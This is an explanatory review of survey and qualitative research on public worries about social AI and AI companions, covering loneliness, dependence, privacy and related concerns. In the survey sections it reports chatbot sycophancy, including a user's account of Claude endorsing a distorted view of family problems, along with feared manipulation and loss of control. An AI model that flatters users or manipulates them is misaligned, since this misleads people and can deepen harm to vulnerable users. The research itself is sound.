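# Public Concerns About Social AI: What People Say in Qualitative Studies

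## What is social AI, and what counts as a public concern about it?

Social AI is artificial intelligence that recognises people's emotions and social behaviour and responds to them. Some social AI has no body, such as a chatbot that answers in text or speech, and some is a robot. Computer scientists who build these systems want them to infer what a person intends and feels, and then act appropriately, for example by not offering help at an awkward moment. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, call this the ability to "read the room".

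An AI companion is a chatbot or robot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Millions of people now talk to AI companions, and many people, both users and non-users, have concerns about them. When researchers let them explain these concerns in their own words, they write about people losing touch with one another, dependence, manipulation, personal data being mishandled, and nobody being held accountable for harm.

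Replika, which launched in 2017, is a typical companion app. Its users name an avatar, decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and talk to it by text or voice. The app stores earlier conversations so that the relationship seems to continue. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika had more than 30 million users by August 2024. ChatGPT is a general chatbot that OpenAI markets mainly for tasks, but someone who talks to it about a row with their partner is using it for comfort. AIBO, Sony's robot dog, is a home robot that people keep as a pet rather than for chores.

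Robots like AIBO are still rare. Of the 200 American adults whom Mathur and colleagues surveyed, 72.5% had never used a robot of any kind, so the researchers had to describe robots in short scenarios. In one, a robot notices you are overwhelmed with work and suggests a break. In another, it alerts you when an elderly parent falls. People's opinions of home robots are mostly about something they have had to imagine, while their opinions of chatbots usually draw on experience.

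### Companion or assistant?

People do not use companions and assistants as separate kinds of product. Manoli and colleagues held 30 interviews and surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. They also cite earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and about a tenth of Replika users went to it for practical help.

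The same language model can discuss a spreadsheet or a divorce, so the user does not have to open a different app. Manoli and colleagues' participants liked much the same things in both chatbots: replies that seemed personal and emotionally apt, constant availability, and patience that no human friend could match. Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University professor who studies how people interact with machines, told Newsday that chatbots are "social things" because they give off social cues and can exchange information. That description applies whether or not a chatbot is marketed for social use.

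In *AI Companions*, a report from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, Linthicum (2026) concludes that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". This implies that the risks of companion apps can arise in any sufficiently capable chatbot. That conclusion does not obviously favour the report's sponsors, since the report grew out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, which sells a general assistant. It also makes companionship harder to count, because surveys about companion apps alone will miss people who confide in ChatGPT, while surveys about chatbots in general will include people who only use them for practical tasks such as finding a recipe.

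### How many people use AI socially

Published estimates range from 4% to 80%. The lowest comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a survey of American adults, and the highest from Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study of young people in Britain. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, found 27%. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reports 33% from a Gallup study of young people. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a youth survey by the Christian organisation Young Life, and The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025) covers one by the American non-profit Common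 Sense Media.

| Source | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven uses in the past six months, including amusement | 27% |
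| Gault, on Gallup | Ages 15 to 22 in 16 countries, May to August 2026 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Crossmap News, on Young Life | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries | Saying they have an AI companion | Over a third |
| The Star, on Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Confiding in an AI companion at least once | Over 70% |
| Autonomy | UK, ages 18 to 24 | Having interacted with an AI companion | 80% |

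The Elon figure needs the most care. When Elon University (2026) announced the results on 2 September, it described the 27% as adults with "significant emotional or social interactions" with chatbots. The screening question was much looser. A person counted as an "AI companion user" if they had used a chatbot for any one of seven purposes: amusement or entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplaying situations or romantic chat. Someone who had used one only for amusement would therefore qualify. The centre acknowledges in its introduction that some of these people may be "fooling around" for the novelty of it.

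According to the methodology published with *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the 27% is a share of a matched sample of 4,031 people interviewed from the polling firm YouGov's online panel. Within that 27%, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for personal advice, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. These shares imply that about 5% of all adult internet users had turned to AI when lonely, about 9% had discussed their feelings with it and about 10% had asked it for personal advice.

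These numbers are very close to Pew's 4% and 10%. The match is partly luck, because Pew asked all adults whether they "ever" use chatbots in these ways, while Elon asked internet users about the past six months. The surveys also worded the purposes differently. Still, they seem to describe much the same population when their questions are similar. Together they suggest that in the first half of 2026, around one American adult in twenty went to a chatbot for company and around one in ten went to one with personal troubles.

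Gallup's 33% has a different problem, which is that Gault describes it in two ways. He writes at one point that a third of the young people "had an AI companion" and at another that a third used AI as a companion. The difference matters because having a companion suggests a lasting relationship, while using AI as one may mean turning to it on a single bad evening. The second version seems closer to what Gallup measured, since the figure comes from a list of uses in which 82% had looked up information with AI and 68% had asked it for advice. The sample was also young and international. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the same study, gives the sample size as 15,925 and notes that young people in the United States, Britain and Canada turned to AI much less than those in Brazil, Japan and Italy. Age matters in the American data as well, where 36% of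 adults under 30 met Elon's loose definition, compared with 14% of those 65 and over.

The highest figures come from Common Sense Media and Autonomy, which surveyed young people and counted anyone who had used an AI companion even once. Autonomy found that only about half of the young Britons who had tried an AI companion used one regularly, and about half of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey saw the bots as tools rather than friends.

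Even whether users call AI a friend can depend on how they are asked. Rainie and Husser asked 1,000 companion users to describe their relationship with AI, and 17% chose the option that it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant, while 45% called it just a tool. Later in the same questionnaire, they asked directly whether users considered AI a friend. 31% said yes, and another 15% said it was more complicated than that.

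### Concern, reported harm and measured effect

A concern is a harm that a person says they worry about, whether or not they have experienced it or anyone has measured it. A reported harm is one that a user says they have experienced. A measured effect is a change that researchers detect by comparison, for instance by assigning some people to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else. News coverage often treats the three as the same, but they can differ widely, as they do for loneliness.

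Concern about loneliness is widespread even among enthusiasts. A majority of the companion users in the Elon survey predicted that AI would probably or definitely increase social isolation and loneliness. Far fewer reported such harms from their own chatbot use, with 7% saying that their chatbot at times made them feel lonely and 6% that it at times discouraged them from talking to other people. Their most common complaint was that the chatbot agreed with them too much (35%), and 15% said it at times made them feel less in touch with reality.

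The majority and the 7% are consistent because people were predicting effects on society in one case and describing their own chats in the other. Many of them may think that other users are more at risk than they are. Someone who has slowly stopped calling friends might also not notice, or might not blame the chatbot. Both the low rate of reported harm and the high rate of concern are therefore weak evidence of how common the harm is.

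Showing an effect requires an experiment or something close to it. Antipov describes one from the University of British Columbia, in which talking with other students lowered students' loneliness by about 9% and talking with a chatbot lowered it by about 2%. This fits neither the fear nor the marketing very well, because the chatbot did not make students lonelier but helped them much less than a fellow student did. Anyone who gave up talking with other students to talk with a chatbot would presumably be worse off.

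The Gallup study also found that young people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than those who did not. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonely, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Gallup's researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their survey. Linthicum, who reviewed a wider body of work, calls the net effect of AI companions an open empirical question.

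A concern can matter even if studies have found no effect. People who have never used an AI companion can still have concerns about the technology, and they have a say in whether such systems belong in schools or care homes. Some concerns are also not predictions about users. For example, an experiment on loneliness cannot answer the objection that no one would be responsible if a companion gave dangerous advice.

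### How researchers collect concerns and count them

Most of the figures above come from closed questions, where people choose from options the researcher supplies. Researchers have three main ways to find out what worries people without suggesting the answer.

The first is an open survey question, which people answer in their own words. In April 2026, Mathur and colleagues asked one in a survey of 200 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants described any concerns or reservations they had about the risks or harms of social AI, or wrote that they had none. An open question collects many answers quickly, but the answers tend to be short, and researchers can't ask participants what they meant.

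An interviewer can ask people what they mean. If someone says he has become "dependent" on Replika, the interviewer can find out whether he means that he enjoys it every evening or that he cannot sleep without it. But interview studies cover small and often unusual groups, such as Manoli and colleagues' 30 heavy users. Other researchers collect forum posts or comments under videos, which people wrote for their own reasons and with no researcher present. It is hard to know who wrote them, and the people with the most dramatic experiences probably post the most.

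All three methods leave the researcher with a pile of text. To count what is in it, she attaches codes, which are labels with written definitions, and the full list of codes with its rules of use is the codebook. Take an invented answer:

> Mum would sit chatting to it all day instead of ringing her sister, and I don't like the idea of it listening in the kitchen.

Mathur and colleagues' codebook has a code for concerns that social AI may reduce, replace or distort human connection. The remark about the neglected sister gets this code. The remark about the listening device gets "data privacy", which covers surveillance and the collection or exposure of personal data, but not "data misuse", because the writer doesn't mention anyone hacking or exploiting the recordings. Two careful coders could disagree about whether "all day" also counts as "overreliance", the code for becoming too dependent.

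The answer therefore receives two codes, or perhaps three. Researchers call this multi-label coding. The prevalence of a code is the share of respondents whose answers received it. In Mathur and colleagues' survey, 33 of the 200 answers received the code for reduced human connection, a prevalence of 16.5%. Prevalence also depends on which respondents are counted. If one leaves out the 73 people who said they had no concerns, the same 33 answers make up 26% of the rest. Because one answer can receive several codes, the percentages for all the codes in this survey add up to 152%.

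A prevalence of 16.5% means that about one person in six thought of the concern and typed it. The writer of the invented answer never mentions hackers, but she might well tick a box about them if a survey offered one.

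## Which worries do people name in their own words?

In three recent studies, researchers asked people to describe the harms of AI in their own words and counted the answers. Only one, the survey by Mathur and colleagues, was about social AI. The other two, by Pew Research Center and the AI company Anthropic, were about AI in general and are useful here mainly as a comparison. A worry that is common in all three studies probably applies to any kind of AI, while one that comes up only in answers about social AI more likely concerns machines that read feelings and keep people company.

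### A survey about social AI

Mathur and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon and Duke universities. Their starting point was that a small number of researchers and developers make most of the decisions about social AI, although the people who will live with it are mostly laypeople, meaning adults with no specialist training in AI. They wanted to know whether laypeople think current AI has social intelligence, which abilities would convince them that it does, where they would accept it, and what harms they worry about. The paper has since changed its title to *When Should AI Read the Room?*

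Participants first read short definitions of an AI agent and of social intelligence, with pictures of chatbots and robots. They then answered five blocks of questions in a fixed order, which took a median of 17.5 minutes.

1. They said whether they had ever dealt with an AI that seemed socially intelligent, and which abilities made it seem so (or would have). 89% said they had, and nearly all of these people meant a chatbot.
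2. They rated eight statements about the most advanced AI they knew of, for example that it recognises human emotion or builds trust.
3. They rated 12 imaginary situations. The researchers had taken four tasks and paired each with a chatbot, a robot that acts on its own and a robot that a person steers from a distance. The tasks were suggesting a break from work, reporting an elderly parent's fall, giving directions in a hospital, and warning a care team about a patient's distress.
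4. They described their concerns, and then ticked which kinds of sound and video a home robot could record and store.
5. They gave their background, including their experience with AI and how well they thought they understood it.

In the third block, participants said whether they would seek out the service in each situation, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for other people. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated being glad it existed for others 0.20 higher on average than wanting it for themselves. Mathur and colleagues call this the support-adoption gap.

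The paper describes the open question about concerns but does not give its exact wording. The question opened the fourth block, after participants had spent much of the survey imagining fall alarms and distress monitors. Some answers reflect this. One person referred to "the conditions or emotions which you've highlighted", and three of the seven answers printed in the paper mention health or healthcare. People who had not imagined these scenarios first might have written less about healthcare and more about chatbots.

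The codebook has 13 codes, including one for having no concerns. Two of the researchers wrote it, and a language model applied it to most of the answers.

| Code | What it covers | People | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concerns | Reporting no concerns or reservations | 73 | 36.5% |
| Reduced human connection | Social AI reducing, replacing or distorting human connection | 33 | 16.5% |
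| Data privacy | Collection, exposure or surveillance of personal data | 33 | 16.5% |
| Overreliance | Users becoming too dependent on social AI | 28 | 14.0% |
| Data misuse | Hacking, misuse or exploitation of the data collected | 23 | 11.5% |
| Accountability and governance | Too little oversight, responsibility or regulation | 20 | 10.0% |
| Manipulation | Social AI persuading, influencing or manipulating users | 20 | 10.0% |
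| Incorrect responses | Made-up information, or answers that mislead users | 20 | 10.0% |
| Replacing human jobs | Social AI taking the place of human workers | 19 | 9.5% |
| Overestimated social ability | Users crediting the AI with more social understanding than it has | 16 | 8.0% |
| Reduced human ability | Weaker human abilities, skills or judgment | 8 | 4.0% |
| Overestimated functional ability | Users crediting the AI with more competence at tasks than it has | 7 | 3.5% |
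| Embodied discomfort | Unease about physical robots, or about their malfunctioning | 4 | 2.0% |

No single concern comes close to a majority. Answers from the 127 people who had any concern received 231 codes, about 1.8 per person, spread widely across topics. Much of the ranking is uncertain because five codes apply to between 19 and 23 people each, and a few different answers would have reordered them. Mathur and colleagues treat the three codes with fewer than ten people as exploratory.

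The table does not show whether more people worry about relationships or personal data, so neither can be called the public's main worry about social AI. Data privacy and data misuse have 56 mentions between them, while reduced connection and overreliance have 61. But one answer can receive both codes in a pair, so each pair could represent as few as 33 people or as many people as it has mentions.

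Answers often combine several worries, and the codes may not record how those worries are connected. One participant began with privacy, moved on to people "leaning on AI for emotional support or decisions instead of others", and finished with the danger of a machine misreading a patient. That answer received codes for data privacy, overreliance, reduced human connection and incorrect responses. The person who referred back to the scenarios thought that people should learn to notice their own stress, with a counsellor's help if necessary. Leaving it to a machine, this person wrote, could "ironically magnify and increase social isolation". This answer was coded as reduced human ability and reduced human connection, but neither code records its causal claim that people who stop looking after themselves also get worse at looking after others.

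A third participant found the idea of "human controlled robots inside homes" scary and would not consent to that kind of access. This answer, coded as both data privacy and embodied discomfort, shows that people can fear the person controlling a robot as well as the robot itself.

The largest group in the table reported no concerns. Mathur and colleagues argue that these 73 people meant what they wrote, since they had to type a sentence saying so and could not leave the box blank or enter "N/A". They also point out that this group found the scenarios more acceptable (0.74 on average, against 0.61 for everyone else), had a smaller support-adoption gap (0.15 against 0.23) and rated current AI as more socially intelligent (3.73 out of 5 against 3.38). This is decent evidence that many of them feel positive about social AI, but some may have been in a hurry, because a stock sentence is much less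 work than an explanation.

### Why Americans rate AI's risks as high

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults from June 2025. Pew finds its participants by drawing home addresses at random, so its results represent the country far better than those of a 200-person online study. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 percentage points.

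The researchers asked people to rate the risks of AI for society as a whole, and 57% rated them high or very high, 26% medium, and 6% low or very low, while 11% were not sure. The researchers then asked those who had chosen high or very high for their main reason. People who rated the risks medium were not asked, although many of them presumably have worries too.

Fewer people answered the question about risks than the headline sample suggests. In Pew Research Center's (2025) questionnaire, the matching question about high benefits appeared on only one survey form and went to 687 people, roughly half of those who qualified. If Pew divided the question about risks in the same way, around 1,400 people answered it, which would still be seven times as many as in Mathur and colleagues' whole survey.

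The most common reason, which 27% gave, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. The next most common were its effect on accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control it (17%) and its use for crime or other bad purposes (11%). New Space Economy (2025), a news site that summarised the survey, puts job losses at 9%.

The top category is mostly a different worry from the one that leads Mathur and colleagues' list, though the two look similar. Pew put abilities and connections under one heading, but its own examples of what people meant are laziness and a loss of creative or critical thinking. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, the chapter on these answers, quotes two people under this heading, and both write about ability without mentioning friendship or loneliness. A woman in her thirties thinks that overcoming hardship is "essential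 to forming our character", and a schoolteacher in her forties worries that children will not develop curiosity or learn to solve problems.

Some of the 27% must have been thinking of relationships, but the published figures don't show how many. When asked directly in a closed question in the same survey, 50% of Americans said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% said it would make them better.

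The 27% is a share of the worried majority, equal to about 15% of all American adults. The other three reasons each come to between 6% and 10% of all adults. These figures are minimums because each person gave only a main reason and nearly half of adults were not asked. Some people outside the worried group raised a similar objection. Among the 18% of adults who rated AI's benefits as low, about a third said AI would erode human abilities and connections.

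Pew's category of control is also broad. People who want stricter regulation and people who fear a robot uprising could both have answered that humans will not be able to control AI. The man in his sixties whom the researchers quote was writing about government, and expected society to be "too slow to regulate and control AI". But Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the open answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films in which machines turn on people.

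### What Claude users told an AI interviewer

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot Claude to be interviewed about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude itself conducted the interviews, asking a set list of questions and making up its own follow-ups. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

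The interviewer first asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Later it asked whether AI could develop in any way "contrary to your vision or what you value". This wording prompts people to name the opposite of a hope they have just described. Someone who wished for help with coding will probably think of bad code before loneliness among teenagers. Anthropic acknowledges that the order of the questions may have led people to dwell on tensions between their hopes and concerns, and on the positive side of AI.

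Claude sorted the answers into 13 categories, and one interview could fall into several. The most common was unreliability (26.7%), which covers invented facts, fake citations and time lost to checking. Jobs and the economy came next (22.3%). Human autonomy and agency (21.9%) was third and covers AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and employers or others forcing AI on them. Lower on the list were worries ranging from cognitive atrophy, the loss of skills and critical thinking through overuse (16.3%), to existential risk, the fear that AI might escape control or wipe out humanity (6.7%). Fewer people raised bias and discrimination (5%), harm to the environment (4%) or harm to children and other vulnerable people (3%).

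The category closest to social AI is wellbeing and dependency, which covers isolation, loneliness, compulsive use and preferring AI companions to humans. It ranks only eleventh of the 13, but its 11.2% share is still about 9,000 people. One American in this group argued that "removing friction from relationships removes something necessary for growth". This person objects to companions that work well, so a better chatbot would strengthen the objection.

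Another 10.8% worried about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with people and encourage their mistakes. One user in the United States said Claude had gone along with a distorted picture of the user's family problems when it should have been more critical.

Anthropic's list has no separate category for manipulation. Anthropic may have counted people who feared it under sycophancy, misinformation (which includes propaganda), or surveillance and privacy (13.1%). One person quoted in the surveillance category, an office worker in the Netherlands, feared a world of advertising and spying in which "everything around me becomes smart in a way that slightly works against me". Mathur and colleagues could well have coded that answer as manipulation.

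Anthropic also counted emotional dependence separately, including any substantial discussion of it in an interview. In this count, 12% of people raised it as a harm, 16% raised emotional support as a benefit, and 22% raised at least one of the two, so about 6% raised both. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be about 2%, so people who value AI's comfort are also unusually likely to fear depending on it. One graduate student had started telling Claude things they could not tell their partner, and said it felt like "an emotional affair".

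This count also separates people who had seen a harm, in their own life or someone else's, from people who only expected it. Of all interviewees, 12% raised emotional dependence, with 5% having seen it and 7% expecting it. Unreliability came up at some point for 37%, and 29% had experienced it. Losing work to AI worried 18%, but only 4% had seen it happen. Unreliability may lead the list partly because people who use a chatbot every day have caught it making things up, while harm to a friendship is slower and much harder to attribute to software.

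Concerns also varied by region. In Western Europe, 17% of people worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia, where cognitive atrophy was a more common worry (18%). In North America, 18% were concerned about governance, compared with 15% worldwide.

About 11% of interviewees, and only 8% of those in North America, expressed no concern, compared with 36.5% of Mathur and colleagues' American sample. Claude users seem unlikely to be that much more worried than other Americans, since they like AI enough to use it. An interviewer's follow-up questions draw out worries that a text box does not, and Anthropic also excluded people who never answered the question about concerns.

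### The three lists side by side

The table below matches the categories as closely as their definitions allow. Pew's column has the four reasons Kennedy and colleagues discuss, plus the figure for jobs. A dash in that column means that fewer people, or nobody, gave the reason. In the other two columns, it means that the researchers had no such category.

| Worry | Mathur and colleagues: social AI, share of 200 US adults | Kennedy and colleagues: AI in general, share of US adults who rated its risks high | Anthropic: AI in general, share of 80,508 Claude users |
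|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker human connection | 16.5% | Part of "abilities and connections", 27% | Part of wellbeing and dependency, 11.2% |
| Depending on AI too much | 14.0% | Part of "abilities and connections", 27% | Part of wellbeing and dependency, 11.2%, and of cognitive atrophy, 16.3% |
| Weaker thinking and skills | 4.0% | Most of "abilities and connections", 27% | Cognitive atrophy, 16.3% |
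| Personal data | Privacy, 16.5%; misuse, 11.5% | – | Surveillance and privacy, 13.1% |
| Manipulation and flattery | Manipulation, 10.0% | – | Sycophancy, 10.8% |
| Crime and other malicious use | – | 11% | 13.0% |
| Weak oversight or loss of control | Accountability and governance, 10.0% | 17% | Autonomy and agency, 21.9%; governance, 14.7%; existential risk, 6.7% |
| The AI's own mistakes | 10.0% | – | Unreliability, 26.7% |
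| False information in society | – | 18% | 13.6% |
| Overrating what the AI can do | Social ability, 8.0%; functional ability, 3.5% | – | – |
| Lost jobs | 9.5% | 9% | 22.3% |
| Unease about physical robots | 2.0% | – | – |
| Loss of meaning and creative work | – | – | 11.7% |
| AI that is too restricted | – | – | 11.7% |
| No concerns | 36.5% | Not asked | About 11% |

Percentages in the same row are not directly comparable. Pew's are shares of people who were already worried, each of whom gave a main reason. Anthropic's come from whole conversations, in which people voiced 2.3 concerns on average, while Mathur and colleagues' participants averaged about 1.2 if those with no concerns count as zero. It is safer to compare the worries near the top of each column.

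Three worries appear in every column: that AI will damage people's abilities or relationships, that nobody will control it properly, and that it will take jobs. False information is nearly a fourth, but people mean different things by it. Pew's respondents worried about fakes and rumours that AI helps spread through society, while Anthropic's interviewees complained more about chatbots giving them wrong answers at work. Someone who distrusts videos of politicians would want a quite different remedy from a lawyer who has found an invented citation.

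The columns differ most clearly in what people expect AI to weaken. People asked about AI in general write mostly about the mind. Pew's examples are about thinking and effort, and in Anthropic's interviews cognitive atrophy is a much more common concern than wellbeing or dependency. People asked about social AI write more about relationships with others. In Mathur and colleagues' survey, reduced human connection has 33 mentions and reduced human ability has eight. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the 28 people counted under overreliance were worried about decisions as well as feelings, but the difference still looks real. It makes sense that the worry changes with the use, since people who have AI write their essays may stop writing them, while people who tell AI their troubles may stop telling their friends.

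Only two kinds of worry are unique to the survey about social AI. One is unease about physical robots, which very few participants mentioned. The other is that people will credit the AI with more understanding than it has. One participant whose answer was coded this way did not trust AI agents "to accurately detect human emotions". This worry arises only when a machine appears to understand feelings, so it would be unlikely to come up in a survey about AI and jobs.

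Manipulation is a less certain case. It has its own code only in the survey about social AI, and a machine that can read moods would understandably prompt this worry. However, not all of the 20 people meant that the machine would manipulate their feelings. One feared that "AI will be manipulated by bad actors in order to spread false information", an answer coded as both manipulation and data misuse. Kennedy and colleagues might have counted it under bad uses or under accurate information.

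Privacy is also a concern with AI in general, but it ranks higher when the subject is social AI. It tied for first among the concerns in Mathur and colleagues' survey, came seventh in Anthropic's interviews, where 13.1% of people raised it, and was not in Pew's top four. The scenarios described systems that monitor emotions in a bedroom or a hospital ward, and these collect more intimate data than a search engine does. Pew asked for a main reason, which may also have hidden privacy concerns if many people worry about privacy without putting it first.

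Of the common worries, errors and lost jobs have the least to do with social AI. They are the top two in Anthropic's interviews, and about one in ten of Mathur and colleagues' participants raised each of them even though the question was about social AI. Participants may have mentioned errors less often in this survey than in Anthropic's interviews partly because of its instructions. Before the scenarios, the researchers told participants to assume that the AI performed at least as well as an average human, and some may have kept that assumption in mind when they reached the question about concerns. Errors can also be social, as when a machine mistakes grief for anger, but the code for incorrect responses does not separate these from factual errors.

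Worry about jobs seems to reflect people's own prospects. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, people were more worried about displacement if AI could do more of their work or if they were early in their careers. This pattern does not depend on whether the AI can recognise emotions. But in jobs that consist largely of social contact, such as care work and hospital reception, worry about jobs overlaps with worry about losing human contact, because a robot that replaces a receptionist also leaves patients with one fewer person to talk to.

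## Why do people fear that social AI will weaken human connection?

People are much more likely to say AI will harm relationships when a pollster asks about it than to bring it up themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll of 1,505 American adults, in which 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people (33% a lot and 36% somewhat). In Pew's survey a year earlier, 50% said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

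Wording may partly explain the gap between the two figures. Kennedy and colleagues let people answer that AI would make no difference, which a quarter chose, or that they were not sure, which a fifth chose. Some of these people might have settled for "somewhat" in Elon's poll. Both polls also asked about AI in general, so a person worried about fake dating profiles could have given the same answer as one worried about chatbot girlfriends.

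The worry is more common among young adults, who use AI companions the most, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain it. In Pew's survey, 58% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships, compared with about four in ten of those 65 and over.

Neither poll included a question about how people thought the damage would happen. The most detailed source on this is a long argument among strangers on YouTube.

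### What people wrote under a video about AI love

In May 2025, the Australian television programme *60 Minutes* posted a report called "Why people are falling in love with A.I. companions". It begins with a developer who builds AI companions for women and a retired American professor who calls her companion her husband. An academic then warns that the technology threatens public health. The last part is about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters.

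Shekhar and Mabaso (2026), in *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, collected all 8,757 comments they could retrieve on the video in March 2026, when it had about 1.8 million views. They first analyzed the whole set with software. One program, which scores wording as positive or negative, rated 38.9% of comments positive, 35.3% negative and 25.8% neutral. Another found words that people associate with trust in 44% of comments, joy in 36%, fear in 36% and sadness in 33%.

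These figures are weak evidence of what commenters thought. A comment like "I would never trust this thing" would add to the count for trust, and Shekhar and Mabaso acknowledge that such programs cannot reliably detect sarcasm. A third program sorted the comments into nine clusters by vocabulary, but 47.3% of them fell into a single cluster of general words about people and relationships. The smaller clusters are more distinctive. In one (11.6% of comments), people used religious language or said that users needed help. In another (3.5%), they compared the story to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system.

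Shekhar and Mabaso then closely read 527 comments, which included the 70 most-liked comments that started a thread and up to seven of the most-liked replies to each. They developed five themes from these comments.

| Theme | What commenters argued | From a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by other people | Users turn to AI after abuse, neglect or betrayal | "it does not mentally abuse me" |
| Authenticity | Whether intimacy with a machine is real, and whether human intimacy is any more so | "Many peoples so called affection is an illusion too" |
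| Loneliness as a social problem | Communities have broken down, so telling lonely people to get out more is no answer | "We have no community anymore" |
| Comfort without challenge | Companions agree too readily, and people need disagreement to grow | "I like a little pushback" |
| Profit | Companies gain from what lonely people confide | "Who owns the information that the human tells the AI character?" |

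In two of these themes, commenters blamed other people or society for the loss of connection and treated AI as a later development. Respondents can't express that view when answering a poll question about whether AI will weaken bonds.

The study can't show how common each view was, because Shekhar and Mabaso did not count comments by theme. Choosing the most-liked comments also favours popular opinions. As a check, they read 120 random comments from other threads and found all five themes there too, although they were looking for themes they had already defined. The video must have shaped the replies, since it invites sympathy for the professor and then ends with a child's death. Shekhar and Mabaso say they studied public discourse, meaning how people argue in one place, and warn against reading it as public opinion.

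### Four different fears

People who say AI will weaken human connection can mean at least four things. A person can believe any one of them without believing the others, and each would need different evidence to support it.

**AI takes time away from people.** Researchers call it displacement when time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) studied reactions to Social.AI, an app that works like a social network except that AI plays all the other users. One critic described the app as "creating ways of never interacting with another person again". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, point out that when someone turns from friends to a chatbot, the friends lose company and support too. A study that surveyed only users would miss this, because a user could be content with an AI companion while the friend they used to call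 gets lonelier.

**AI makes people less patient with one another.** Friends are sometimes busy, and they disagree with you. One YouTube commenter thought companions would stop people from making real friends because "the bot will always be superior". Another was glad to have a husband who disagreed, and did not want "an echo chamber telling me how wonderful I am". Shekhar and Mabaso connect such comments to what scholars call social deskilling, in which people get used to relationships that take little effort and lose the ability to negotiate with others. This could happen even to someone who spends half an hour a day with a companion, and a more agreeable companion would presumably make it worse.

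**AI teaches people to expect the wrong things from intimacy.** An AI companion is always available and never needs looking after. Someone whose first experience of romance is with a chatbot might come to think that a partner who is tired or wants something in return is a bad partner. They might also overrate what the chatbot gives them. One commenter wondered what users would do when they fell ill, since a companion can't bring them "chicken soup" or take them to the doctor. Others replied that plenty of human partners don't either, and one had found that male partners "bail on you when you get sick".

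No experiment will settle the philosophical question of whether love for a machine is real love, and some commenters thought it was enough that the user's feelings were real. But researchers could measure whether people who use AI companions become less satisfied with their human partners, which is the part of the dispute that concerns human connection.

**AI gives families and institutions an excuse to stop caring.** A son who rings his mother every evening to check on her might ring less often once he has a fall alarm like the one Mathur and colleagues described to their participants. The commenters Shekhar and Mabaso quote mostly thought that care had already been withdrawn, and one blamed a "lack of community spaces that aren't tied to spending money". Shekhar and Mabaso draw on earlier scholarship to argue that companion apps fill a "care vacuum" left by shrinking welfare systems, and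 encourage people to deal with loneliness by buying something instead of acting together.

If that is right, AI companions could do harm even if every user is happy with them, because satisfied users are less likely to demand a day centre. This fear is also the hardest of the four to test, because a researcher would have to compare towns or care homes, and the studies below all compare individuals.

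### Experiments lasting days or weeks

Most of the research measures loneliness, which is more relevant to the fear about time than to the other three. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 sources published up to January 2026. It describes the evidence that AI companions lastingly reduce loneliness as still emerging, and finds little evidence on whether they displace human relationships.

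The evidence for short-term relief is better. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. It seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard. People also underestimated how much better the conversation would make them feel. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor, told Schoenberger, who wrote about the paper for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, that it was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

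The University of British Columbia experiment that Antipov described gave a less encouraging result. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-semester student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. Loneliness fell by 2% among the chatbot users, but this is not good evidence that the chatbot helped, because it did no better than the journal.

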